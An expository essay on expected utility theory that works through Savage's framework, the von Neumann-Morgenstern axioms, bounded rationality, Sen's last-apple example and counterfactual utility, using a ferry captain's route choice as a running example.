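# How expected utility theory represents objectives, constraints and bounded rationality

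## Acts, states, consequences and the limits on choice

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should relate to what the agent wants and believes. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns a number to each possible result of an option, weights each number by the probability of that result, and ranks the options by the weighted average. Economists use it to model consumers and insurance markets, and philosophers use it to say what practical rationality requires. The agent is usually a person, but may also be a family, a firm or a state. Real agents have limited money, follow rules and have to decide before they have finished thinking, and it is far from obvious that ranking options by a single number can represent all these limits.

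### Describing a decision

A ferry captain has a crossing scheduled and doesn't know whether a storm is coming. She can sail directly across open water, take a longer sheltered route behind the islands, or stay in port. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) divides such problems into states, consequences and acts, a division that is now standard.

A *state* is a description of the world that leaves nothing relevant out, here either "calm" or "storm". The captain cannot control which state occurs. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to her, which for Savage could involve money, health, the approval of friends or the will of God. An *act* is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. The act "sail direct" assigns a fast crossing to calm weather and a dangerous crossing to a storm. Savage counts two acts as one if they have the same consequence as each other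 in every state.

His own example was an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states and three acts, the table has six entries. The best is a six-egg omelet, and the worst is no omelet and the loss of five good eggs. Using the saucer avoids the worst entry but leaves a saucer to wash in either state. The captain faces roughly the same trade-off with the sheltered route.

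Savage represented an agent's uncertainty about what her acts would lead to by moving it into the states. If the captain is unsure whether her hull would survive a storm, "storm" splits into "storm, and the hull holds" and "storm, and the hull fails". He represented decisions that follow one another in time by letting an act be a whole plan. The captain can adopt the plan "sail direct, and turn back at the lighthouse if the wind rises" now, so it goes into the table as a single act. Savage admitted that nobody could plan a whole life, or even a picnic, in this way.

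How much detail a consequence needs is harder to settle. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma considers a choice between a year on a boat and a year at home, with one state in which the boat is seaworthy and one in which it isn't. She calls her own table "hopelessly underspecified" because she would also care how much money she had. She reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is too coarse if some further circumstance would make the agent like the outcome more or less. If the captain would mind a rough crossing more with schoolchildren aboard, the table has to show whether children are aboard.

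### Preference and ordinal utility

The agent compares options by *preference*. A ≽ B means that the captain finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. Savage wanted to identify preference through decisions rather than introspection. For him, preferring one act to another means, loosely, that one would choose it if those two were the only acts available. Because a choice alone can't distinguish preference from indifference, he suggested adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts and seeing whether the decision changes, though he conceded that this assumes the tester already knows what counts as a bonus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice rather than as choice itself.

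The standard theory puts two conditions on preference. *Completeness* requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. *Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness is easy to satisfy if preference is only a disposition to choose, since an agent who has to choose will choose something. It is a stronger requirement if preference is a judgement, because the agent may have no ranking of some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, therefore require only that the agent could fill any gaps in her ranking without violating the other requirements of rationality, transitivity in particular.

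The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent holds A, finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small fee to swap C for A. She ends up with what she started with, minus the fee. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, are not persuaded, because what matters may change from one comparison to the next. Speed might matter most when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. John Broome replies that if the comparison really changes how the agent sees a car, the description of the car should include that change.

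Thoma sets out a problem with that answer. If "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different options, one can redescribe any cycle of preferences so that it is no longer a cycle, and transitivity forbids nothing. Broome responds by adding requirements of indifference, which bar a rational agent from caring about certain differences. This seems to solve the problem, but it brings in a view about what is worth caring about, which the two conditions alone do not contain.

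If both conditions hold and there are finitely many options, numbers can always represent the ranking. To prove this, let u(A) be the number of options in the set, including A itself, that A is at least as good as.

- If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. So u(A) ≥ u(B).
- If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≽ A, so B's count takes in everything in A's count. It also takes in B itself, which A's count leaves out. So u(B) > u(A).

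Hence u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Conversely, a ranking can be represented this way only if it is complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers has both properties.

Of the six consequences, the captain likes a fast, calm crossing best, then a slow, calm crossing, then a day in port in either weather (two consequences she likes equally), then a slow, rough crossing, and last a dangerous one. Counting how many of the six each consequence is at least as good as, including itself, gives 6, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1.

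MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* (2015) extends the result to countably infinite sets. But an infinite set may have no best member. Savage proved that every finite set of acts contains at least one to which the agent prefers no other. He then gave the example of a person who can choose any income strictly below $100,000 a year. If pennies were divisible, a higher income would always be available.

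A function like u is an *ordinal utility* function, which means that only the order of its values matters. Any other assignment with the same order, such as 100, 7, 3, 3, 2 and 0, represents the captain's ranking equally well. Calling her a maximiser of ordinal utility means only that she chooses a top-ranked option.

### The captain's expected utilities

Averaging also requires numbers whose spacing is meaningful. Such numbers can be derived from preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities, if those preferences satisfy some further axioms. Suppose the captain has such a scale, and let q be the probability of a storm.

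| Act | Calm (probability 1 − q) | Storm (probability q) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail direct | 12 | −5 | 12 − 17q |
| Sheltered route | 6 | 0 | 6 − 6q |
| Stay in port | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column gives each act's expected utility, which is the sum of its utilities in each state multiplied by the probability of that state. For the direct route, this is 12(1 − q) − 5q, or 12 − 17q. The direct and sheltered routes tie when 12 − 17q = 6 − 6q, so q = 6/11, or about 0.55. The sheltered route ties with staying in port when 6 − 6q = 2, so q = 2/3. The captain should therefore sail direct if the chance of a storm is below 6/11, take the sheltered route if it is between 6/11 and 2/3, and stay in port if it is above 2/3. For the direct route, the sheltered route and staying in port, the expected utilities are 8.6, 4.8 and 2 at q = 0.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 2 at q = 0.6, and −1.6, 1.2 and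 2 at q = 0.8.

If the captain takes the sheltered route, she will always find in hindsight that another choice would have been better: sailing direct if the weather was calm, or staying in port if there was a storm. The sheltered route still has the highest expected utility over a narrow range of probabilities, because it is never very bad.

These results depend on the spacing between the utilities. If the 12 were a 7, the six consequences would keep the same order, but the direct route would score 7 − 12q and beat the sheltered route only when q is below 1/6. At q = 0.3, the sheltered route scores 4.2 in both cases, while the direct route scores 6.9 with the 12 and 3.4 with the 7, so the better route changes. Ordinal utility can't determine which pair of scores is right.

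### Where a limit can enter

So far the captain has been able to choose any of the three acts. The *feasible set*, or menu, contains the options open to her on a given occasion. Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) describes a rational agent as someone who asks what is feasible, what is desirable, and which feasible option is most desirable. This description predicts nothing about a single decision, because an observer can always say that the agent chose what she thought best. It does make predictions across decisions if we assume that desirability doesn't depend on feasibility, so that the agent ranks two options the same way whatever else is on the menu. An option chosen from a large menu must then also be chosen from any smaller menu that includes it. At q = 0.6 the captain chooses the sheltered route from all three acts, so she should still choose it if the harbourmaster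 closes the open water.

A limit on the captain could enter this picture in three places:

- It may remove an option from the feasible set: there is no fuel for the long route, so the sheltered row comes out of the table.
- It may be a term in the utility function: she accepts a rule against endangering passengers, so a dangerous crossing gets a lower number than it otherwise would.
- It may be a fact about how she decides: she has ten minutes to read the forecast and must act on whatever she has gathered by then.

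Removing an option does not change the captain's ranking. If she lacks the fuel for the sheltered route and q = 0.6, she stays in port, which has a utility of 2, rather than sail direct, which has an expected utility of 1.8, but she still prefers the sheltered route. With only the direct route and the port available, she switches between them at q = 10/17, or about 0.59. A term in the utility function changes the ranking itself, so it applies on every menu that includes a dangerous crossing. A limit on deciding can change what she does even when the menu and the utilities stay the same. If she reads only yesterday's outlook, which put q at 0.3, she sails direct, although a full reading would have given her 0.6 and she would have taken the sheltered route behind the islands.

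Limits within the agent, as well as limits in the world, can determine the feasible set. Herbert Simon, whose work began the study of bounded rationality (rational choice by agents with limited information and computing power), pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that an animal's top speed is a fact about its body and also determines which alternatives it has. He thought that limits on computing capacity might count as constraints in the same way. He also distinguished the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers.

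The facts about the captain don't determine where her ten-minute limit belongs in the model. A modeller could say that she considers only some of the routes available to her. Or the modeller could redefine her acts as ways of deciding, such as "read for ten minutes, then choose", and exclude "study the whole forecast". The two models can predict the same choice this morning but different choices tomorrow, when she has an hour.

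Rubinstein lists the standard model's assumptions about choice. The agent knows exactly which options she has, ranks all of them, calculates without limit or error, and ignores differences in wording between logically equivalent descriptions of the options. He notes that the instruction to pick the option with the highest utility looks simple but may be very complex to carry out. A shortage of time or computing power directly conflicts with these assumptions, so it is probably the hardest kind of limit to fit into the formalism.

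### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theory

Whether the hurried captain made a mistake depends on what one is using the theory for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes three aims. A *descriptive* theory explains or predicts what people decide. A *normative* theory supplies the standard for judging a decision. A *prescriptive* theory recommends what an agent ought to do, given such a standard and what that agent can manage. All three kinds of theory apply to arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the normative standard for sums with whole numbers, for children and adults alike, but they don't describe how anyone adds and would be a poor way to teach addition.

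Savage thought his theory could crudely predict behaviour, but he mainly used it normatively, to check his own decisions for consistency. He defended transitivity by describing his own reaction to violating it. When he noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did when he found that his beliefs contradicted each other, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. He admitted that he could not refute someone who reported no such discomfort.

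Simon's later work distinguishes a standard from advice in another way, by separating substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals within the given conditions and constraints, however the agent arrived at it. Procedural rationality concerns how the agent decides. Thoma draws the practical conclusion that expected utility theory could be a good normative theory but a bad guide to action, if most agents calculate their expected utilities badly and would do better with a simpler method.

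The captain's table illustrates this. Suppose she adopts the rule "sail direct if a storm is less likely than not, and otherwise stay in port". Under this rule she never takes the sheltered route, and she fails to maximize expected utility whenever q lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The loss is largest at q = 1/2, where her expected utility is 2 instead of 3.5. To follow the rule, she only needs to find out whether the probability of a storm is below one half, and ten minutes may be enough for that.

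## What a utility function says about an agent's objectives

The captain's utilities of 12, 6, 2, 0 and −5 determined which route she should take, but she needs a way to arrive at such numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern provided one in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent's preferences also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between those utilities.

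### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery gives each of finitely many consequences with a stated probability. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The theory assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chances, so that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same to her as the simple lottery it amounts to. The axioms are:

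- *Ordering.* Her preferences among lotteries are complete and transitive.
- *Continuity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- *Independence.* For any lottery C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

The rationale for independence is that both mixtures carry the same chance of C, so her opinion of C shouldn't affect how she ranks them. All the axioms have critics. Some agents cannot rank every pair of options, some refuse any chance of particular consequences, and many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

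Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a function u from consequences to numbers such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here EU(L) is the expected utility of L, calculated from u and the probabilities in L.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the measurement with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok's utility is the probability of Cardiff in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If a tiny chance of Cardiff were enough to match Bangkok, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam on her scale.

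The proof applies this method to every consequence. By continuity, each consequence has a matching lottery between the best and the worst. By independence, a higher chance of the best is always better, so there is only one match. Let u(O) be the chance of the best consequence in the lottery that matches O. Independence also implies that the agent is indifferent when each prize in a lottery is replaced with its matching lottery. The result is a lottery between only the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best equals the expected utility of the original. The agent therefore prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. For the traveller, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is equivalent to a 3/8 (0.375) chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so she would prefer a 0.4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise.

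### Scale, zero and subject matter

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the traveller gives Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's value to Cardiff's. In general, if the expectation of u represents an agent's preferences, so does the expectation of au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function's expectation represents them. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

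The captain's numbers run from −5 to 12. Adding 5 to each and dividing by 17 gives 1 for a fast, calm crossing, 11/17 for a slow, calm one, 7/17 for a day in port, 5/17 for a slow, rough crossing and 0 for a dangerous one. So if her original numbers were right, she is indifferent between a slow, calm crossing and a gamble with an 11/17 chance of a fast, calm crossing and a 6/17 chance of a dangerous one. On this scale, sailing direct scores 1 − q and the sheltered route scores 11/17 − 6q/17, so the two routes still tie at q = 6/11.

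Changing the scale preserves comparisons between differences in utility, but not ratios of utilities. A fast, calm crossing had twice the utility of a slow, calm one on the old scale (12 to 6), but on the new scale the ratio is 17 to 11. Such ratios would be meaningful only if there were a special reason to assign zero to a particular option, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, that takes a further argument. Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may rank the cities in the same order and assign Bangkok the same utility of 3/4, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. Their utilities give no reason to send one of them to Cardiff rather than the other.

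Utility in this sense represents an agent's preferences, not amounts of money. A shopkeeper may prefer $40,000 for certain to an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50,000 on average. If $0 has utility 0 and $100,000 has utility 1, her choice implies only that $40,000 has a utility above 1/2. Utility also differs from pleasure, which is what the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. A patient who would rather hear a grim diagnosis than stay cheerfully ignorant gives the diagnosis the higher utility, even if she expects it to make her miserable. A utility function need not be selfish either, because the axioms don't restrict what the consequences are. The captain might care only about her passengers' safety, and her utilities would then measure how she trades one risk to them against another.

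### A summary of choices or a measure of desires

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, so what a utility means depends on whether preferences are choices or judgements. If they are choices, as revealed-preference economists believe, a utility function summarises what an agent does. If they are judgements, utilities measure desires that explain what the agent does.

The case for the summary reading is strongest when the aim is prediction. An economist studying insurance can fit a utility function to the policies households bought last year and use it to predict what they will buy next year. The same function may fit a household that compared premiums carefully, one that copied its neighbours and one that took a broker's advice. Claiming that the function measures their desires would add a psychological hypothesis that the economist doesn't need and has no data to test. The Stanford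 Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh as recent defenders of revealed preference, at least within empirical economics.

However, a summary of choices can't explain those choices. If "the sheltered route has the highest expected utility for the captain" means only that she would choose it, it gives no reason why she would. She also can't use it as advice, because she would have to know what she was going to choose first. If her utilities measure how much she wants a fast passage and fears a dangerous one, she can apply them to a crossing she has never made. Most of the choices the function summarises are also hypothetical. Nobody has ever offered the captain an 11/17 chance of a fast, calm crossing, for example, and her desires are the obvious explanation of how she would respond to such an offer.

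The theorem can't establish the desire reading by itself, because the same preferences fit other mathematical forms. The philosopher Lyle Zynda, and later Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, made this point about Savage's theorem. It also holds for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as the traveller example shows. We can replace each utility u with w = 2ᵘ, so that Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok about 1.68 and Cardiff 2. Instead of averaging these numbers, we then raise each one to the power of its probability and multiply the results. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam scores √2, or about 1.41. This rule ranks every lottery exactly as expected utility does. But the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on the first scale, and only about 2.1 times as large on the second. The uniqueness result doesn't exclude the second scale, because it covers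 only functions whose values are combined by averaging. We therefore can't tell from the traveller's preferences among lotteries which scale, if either, matches the strength of her desires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the expected utility form still seems to be the best explanation of such preferences. It is the simpler of the two rules, but simplicity is weak evidence about anyone's psychology, and independent evidence would be better. In 1936 Franz Alt constructed a utility scale on which the sizes of the intervals are meaningful, without using lotteries. If the traveller could compare the two steps directly and judged the first to be three times as large as the second, that would support reading her lottery-based utilities as strengths of desire. An answer of "about twice" would count against that reading.

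Expected utility theory appears to demand both that an agent's preferences be consistent and that she prefer effective means to her ends. The theorem makes these look like a single demand, since anyone with consistent preferences chooses as if she were pursuing the ends in her utility function. On the desire reading, however, the captain's preferences could satisfy every axiom and still serve her actual ends badly. This is impossible on the summary reading, because she has no ends apart from those her choices define. The axioms alone establish only that a utility function exists, and any other conclusion about her objectives needs a further premise about her mind.

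### The last apple

Both readings require a list of consequences before assigning utilities, and what is on the list can determine whether an agent counts as consistent. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses an example from Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes an apple from the fruit basket when two are left but goes without, out of politeness, when only one is left.

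The guest's choices violate what Sen called condition α, which requires an agent to stick with her choice when the menu shrinks but still contains it. The captain met this requirement when the harbourmaster closed the open water. The guest chooses apple y when the menu is "nothing, apple y or apple z" but rejects the same apple when the menu is "nothing or apple y". No utility function over these three options can fit both choices, because y would need a higher utility than nothing to fit the first and a lower one to fit the second.

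The guest doesn't seem irrational, though. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

The standard repair is to describe the consequences more fully. The guest cares whether she is taking the last apple, so "an apple, with another left in the basket" and "the last apple" should be different consequences. If their utilities are 2 and 0, and going without has a utility of 1, she takes an apple when there are two in the basket and abstains when there is only one. Condition α no longer fails, because the last apple never appears on the larger menu. The new description also yields predictions. Suppose the guest sees only one apple but thinks there is a probability r that the host has more in the kitchen, which would make taking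 it fine. Taking the apple then has an expected utility of 2r, compared with 1 for going without, so she should take it if r is above 1/2.

The description of a consequence may also have to include how the choice came about. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences can be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest who would never take the last apple herself may eat it if the host puts it on her plate. Taking the last apple and being given it are then different consequences.

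Another of Sen's examples looks similar but needs a different treatment. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about him from the larger menu. Bossert and Suzumura distinguish tea in a house free of cocaine from tea in a house where people use it. She prefers the first (with a utility of 10, say) to staying at home (4), and staying at home to the second (0). She should then accept an invitation to tea as long as she thinks the house is more than 40% likely to be free of cocaine. The offer of cocaine lowers that probability to zero, which changes her decision without changing her ranking of the consequences. The second apple doesn't change the dinner guest's beliefs about anyone, so only a fuller description of what she is taking can account for her choices.

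### The charge of emptiness

Once redescription is allowed, it is hard to see where it should stop. We can describe each option together with its menu, so that "apple y from a one-apple basket" and "apple y from a two-apple basket" count as different consequences. If we then assign a utility of 1 to every option the agent chooses from its menu and 0 to every option she rejects, she maximises utility whatever she chooses. A guest who took apples only when there was a pear in the basket would maximise utility just as the polite guest does. With no limit on redescription, the claim that rational agents maximise utility rules out no pattern of choice.

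One reply is to limit the descriptions a theorist may use, as John Broome does with the requirements of indifference he used to defend transitivity. A reasonable person can care whether taking the last apple deprives other guests, but probably not whether there is a pear nearby, without some further story. With this limit, the theory can again be used to criticise choices, but Sen's conclusion still stands, because the test of consistency now relies on a judgement about the agent's values.

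Bossert and Suzumura keep the original descriptions of the options and restrict which ones an agent may choose. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. An agent's choices are rational relative to the norm if there is a preference relation such that, on every menu, she chooses exactly the permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. For the dinner guest, the list has a single entry, which forbids apple y when the menu is "nothing or apple y". She can then prefer an apple to nothing on every menu and still leave the last apple, because going without is the only permitted option. In this model she would like the last apple but gives it up, whereas under the redescription she doesn't want it, all things considered. The norm also rules out taking the apple however much she wants it, while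 under the redescription a strong enough craving can always make taking it the better option.

They prove that such a preference relation exists exactly when the agent's choices satisfy one condition. Say that x is revealed to be at least as good as y if the agent chose x from some menu on which y was permitted. The condition is that if a permitted option is revealed to be at least as good as every permitted option on a menu, the agent must choose it from that menu. With no norms, this is the ordinary theory of revealed preference. But the only restriction on the list of forbidden pairs is that it must leave at least one permitted option on each menu. A theorist can therefore forbid whatever the agent didn't choose, which makes every pattern of choice rational relative to that norm and the theory empty again. The norm has content only if there is evidence for it apart from the choices it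 is supposed to explain, such as what the guest was taught about table manners.

One can also accept the charge but deny that it matters much. On this view, expected utility theory is a scheme for organising claims about what agents believe and want. Like Newton's second law, which yields no predictions until someone adds a claim about what forces are acting, it needs further claims before it can be tested. "The guest maximises utility" has no content alone, but if we add that the guest minds taking the last apple and doesn't mind anything else about the basket, it follows that she should ignore pears and that the 1/2 threshold should hold. If she fails these tests, the theorist has to give up that claim about what she minds. This seems to me a fair account of how economists use the theory. But it makes the theory much weaker as a normative standard, because we can no longer use the axioms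 to show that someone is irrational until an independent argument has settled what she cares about.

### Consequences that include what would have happened

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) takes redescription further than the apple example. It considers a physician who must choose between an experimental drug and the standard treatment. Suppose that two patients take the drug and die, but one would have died on the standard treatment too, while the other would have lived. A utility function that depends only on the treatment and its result assigns both deaths the same number. A physician who believes in doing no harm may think the second death worse, because the drug caused it. A *counterfactual utility* function can represent this judgment because it depends on the treatment she chooses and on what would happen to the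 patient under each available treatment.

Critics had argued that such utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Koch and colleagues answer that this depends on what the preferences are about. If a consequence includes the decision, the patient's characteristics and the outcome under every treatment, the original theorem applies unchanged. They then identify the extra axiom that leads back to ordinary utility. It requires indifference between two prospects that involve the same decision, the same patient characteristics and the same chances for the actual outcome, whatever would have happened under the other treatments. This is in effect one of Broome's requirements of indifference, stated as a separate premise, so a physician can see exactly what she would be accepting.

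Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had illustrated the objection with a game of Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose the player scores 1 if she picks the first gun and survives when the second would have killed her, 1/2 if she picks the second and survives when the first would have killed her, and 0 otherwise. If the two outcomes are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, and the second has 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7, or 3/42. The player should therefore pick the deadlier gun, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. About 83% of defendants avoid rearrest if released, against 86% under bail. If the outcomes are again independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge might reasonably give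 more weight to the harm that coercion causes than to the harm it prevents, and so prefer release. The example defends the formalism well enough, since it shows that the roulette result was absurd because the utilities were wrong for a roulette player, though they could be reasonable for a judge.

Their defence of transitivity is more open to the objection that it is empty. Take three lotteries with equally likely prizes: a gives 2, 4 or 9, b gives 1, 6 or 8, and c gives 3, 5 or 7. An agent who wants only to end up with more than the alternative would have given her will choose a over b, b over c and c over a, because each wins with probability 5/9. Koch and colleagues reply that there is no cycle among the full descriptions, since "a, when the alternative was b" and "a, when the alternative was c" are different items. Redescribing the options in this way is what threatened to make transitivity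 forbid nothing. The axioms still constrain her, but only through comparisons across different situations, such as whether she would rather have a with b as the alternative or b with c as the alternative. Koch and colleagues require her to have such preferences, and give the example of an official who can afford to run a programme in only one of two cities, but someone who just picks a treatment for a patient never has to reveal such preferences.

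Richer consequences are also harder to assign probabilities to. No trial can show how the same patient would have fared on both treatments, so data generally don't determine an expected counterfactual utility. Koch and Imai had shown earlier that the data always determine it only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each treatment's outcome. With two treatments, maximizing a utility of that form always leads to the same choice as maximizing some ordinary utility function, but with three or more the choice can differ. The physician who simply gives more weight to a death she causes than to one she fails to prevent has a utility function outside this class. To use it, she must either assume how the two outcomes are correlated or work with upper and lower bounds on the expected utility, which may be too wide to determine which treatment to give.

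## Savage's theorem and what it demands of acts and consequences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, but nobody has told the captain the probability of a storm. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed how to recover such a probability from an agent's bets. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain his method as a game. The captain names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a storm, and her opponent then decides whether she buys or sells the ticket at that price. If she thinks a storm has a probability of 0.25, she should name $25, because at any other price her opponent could leave her with the worse side of the deal. This works only if she values money in proportion to its amount. Savage's theorem of 1954 doesn't need that assumption, and it derives probabilities and utilities together from the agent's preferences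 among acts.

### The seven postulates

An *event* is a set of states, such as all the states in which there is a storm. Below, f, g, h and k are acts, E and F are events, and x and y (with or without a prime) are consequences. A consequence also stands for the constant act that gives it in every state. The act fEh gives f's consequence if E occurs and h's consequence if it doesn't. The phrase "f ≽ g *given E*" means that fEh ≽ gEh for every act h. An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event.

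- *P1, ordering.* The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- *P2, the sure-thing principle.* fEh ≽ gEh exactly when fEk ≽ gEk. States in which two acts have the same consequence don't affect their ranking.
- *P3, state neutrality.* If E is not null, x ≽ y given E exactly when x ≽ y. Learning which event has occurred doesn't change the ranking of consequences.
- *P4, independence of the prize.* If x ≻ x′ and y ≻ y′, then xEx′ ≽ xFx′ exactly when yEy′ ≽ yFy′. An agent who would rather stake $100 on E than on F would also rather stake $200 on E.
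- *P5, non-triviality.* x ≻ y for some x and y.
- *P6, small events.* If f ≻ g, then for any x there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i. Changing either act on a small enough event doesn't reverse the preference.
- *P7, dominance for infinite cases.* If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E, and the same holds with both preferences reversed. Here g(s) is the constant act that gives what g gives in s.

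Savage introduced P2 with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, and so buys it without waiting. Pawitan and Lee point out that this story is really about dominance, because it compares only two acts and P2 relates four. They illustrate P2 with a horse race instead:

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
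|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Someone who prefers the first bet to the second must prefer the third to the fourth. The two bets in each pair pay the same if horse C wins, so only her opinion of horses A and B should matter. Allais's pair of choices violates this principle, just as it violates independence.

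P1 to P4 are supposed to describe how a rational agent's preferences fit together. P5 and P6 only provide enough structure for measurement, and nobody is irrational for violating them. A person who is indifferent between all consequences violates P5, though she may well think rain more likely than snow. P6 fails whenever there are only two states. Suppose the states are "calm" and "storm", and a captain prefers getting $100 in both states to getting it only in a storm. Replacing the $100 with nothing in calm weather turns the first act into the second, and "calm" cannot be divided to make a smaller change. If the states also include the results of many coin tosses, "calm" can be divided into smaller parts, such as "calm, and twenty heads in a row".

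P7 is harder to classify. Savage regarded it as a stronger sure-thing principle, which makes it a demand of rationality, but he needed it only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Given P1 and P2, P3 is equivalent to ordinary dominance, the principle that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Pawitan and Lee note that P7 implies dominance and therefore makes P3 redundant.

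### From bets to probabilities

The proof begins by defining "at least as probable as" through bets. If x ≻ y, then E is at least as probable as F exactly when xEy ≽ xFy. P5 guarantees that two such prizes exist, and P4 guarantees that any other such pair would give the same order. P2 makes the order behave like an order of probabilities. If G can't occur together with E or with F, then E is at least as probable as F exactly when "E or G" is at least as probable as "F or G". In the horse race example, G is C's victory.

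The captain's probability of a storm can be measured with a die. Suppose she doesn't mind which face she stakes a prize on, so that each has probability 1/6 for her. She prefers $100 if there is a storm to $100 if the die shows 1 or 2, but she doesn't prefer it to $100 if the die shows 1, 2 or 3. Her probability of a storm is therefore above 1/3 and no higher than 1/2. Sailing direct is best whenever that probability is below 6/11, so she knows enough to choose her route. Two dice can narrow the range, because they have 36 equally likely results. If she prefers the bet on a storm to a bet on 14 of them but not to a bet on 15, the probability lies between 0.389 and 0.417. The bets in each comparison offer the same prize, so it doesn't matter how she values money.

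Savage couldn't assume that every agent has a die she considers fair. The order of events by probability isn't enough to yield numbers either. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, cite an order over the subsets of a five-member set that has all the properties described so far but that no assignment of probabilities can match. P6 solves both problems because it implies that if E is more probable than F, the states can be divided into events so small that adding any one of them to F still leaves E more probable.

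With such small events, Savage could divide any non-null event into two parts and a remainder, so that neither part was more probable than the other part and the remainder together. He then divided the remainder in the same way and added the pieces to the two parts. Each new remainder is at most half as probable as the one before, and in the limit the two parts are equally probable. Repeating the whole process on each part gives 2ⁿ equally probable events for any n, which take the place of the faces of the die. If E is more probable than k of them but not more probable than k + 1, its probability lies between k/2ⁿ and (k + 1)/2ⁿ, and as n grows this range shrinks to a single number.

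The last step joins infinitely many pieces into one event, so infinite unions of events must be events too. Savage thought this assumption peculiar in a theory that required only finite additivity, meaning that the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up. Gaifman and Liu prove that he didn't need it. They divide the states into many parts at once and shrink all the remainders together until their total is negligible. This gives a unique probability, though there may be no event with a probability of exactly 1/2. Finite additivity also has a drawback that Pawitan and Lee consider serious. If the states are divided into infinitely many events, the probability of rain may lie outside the range of its probabilities conditional on each of those events.

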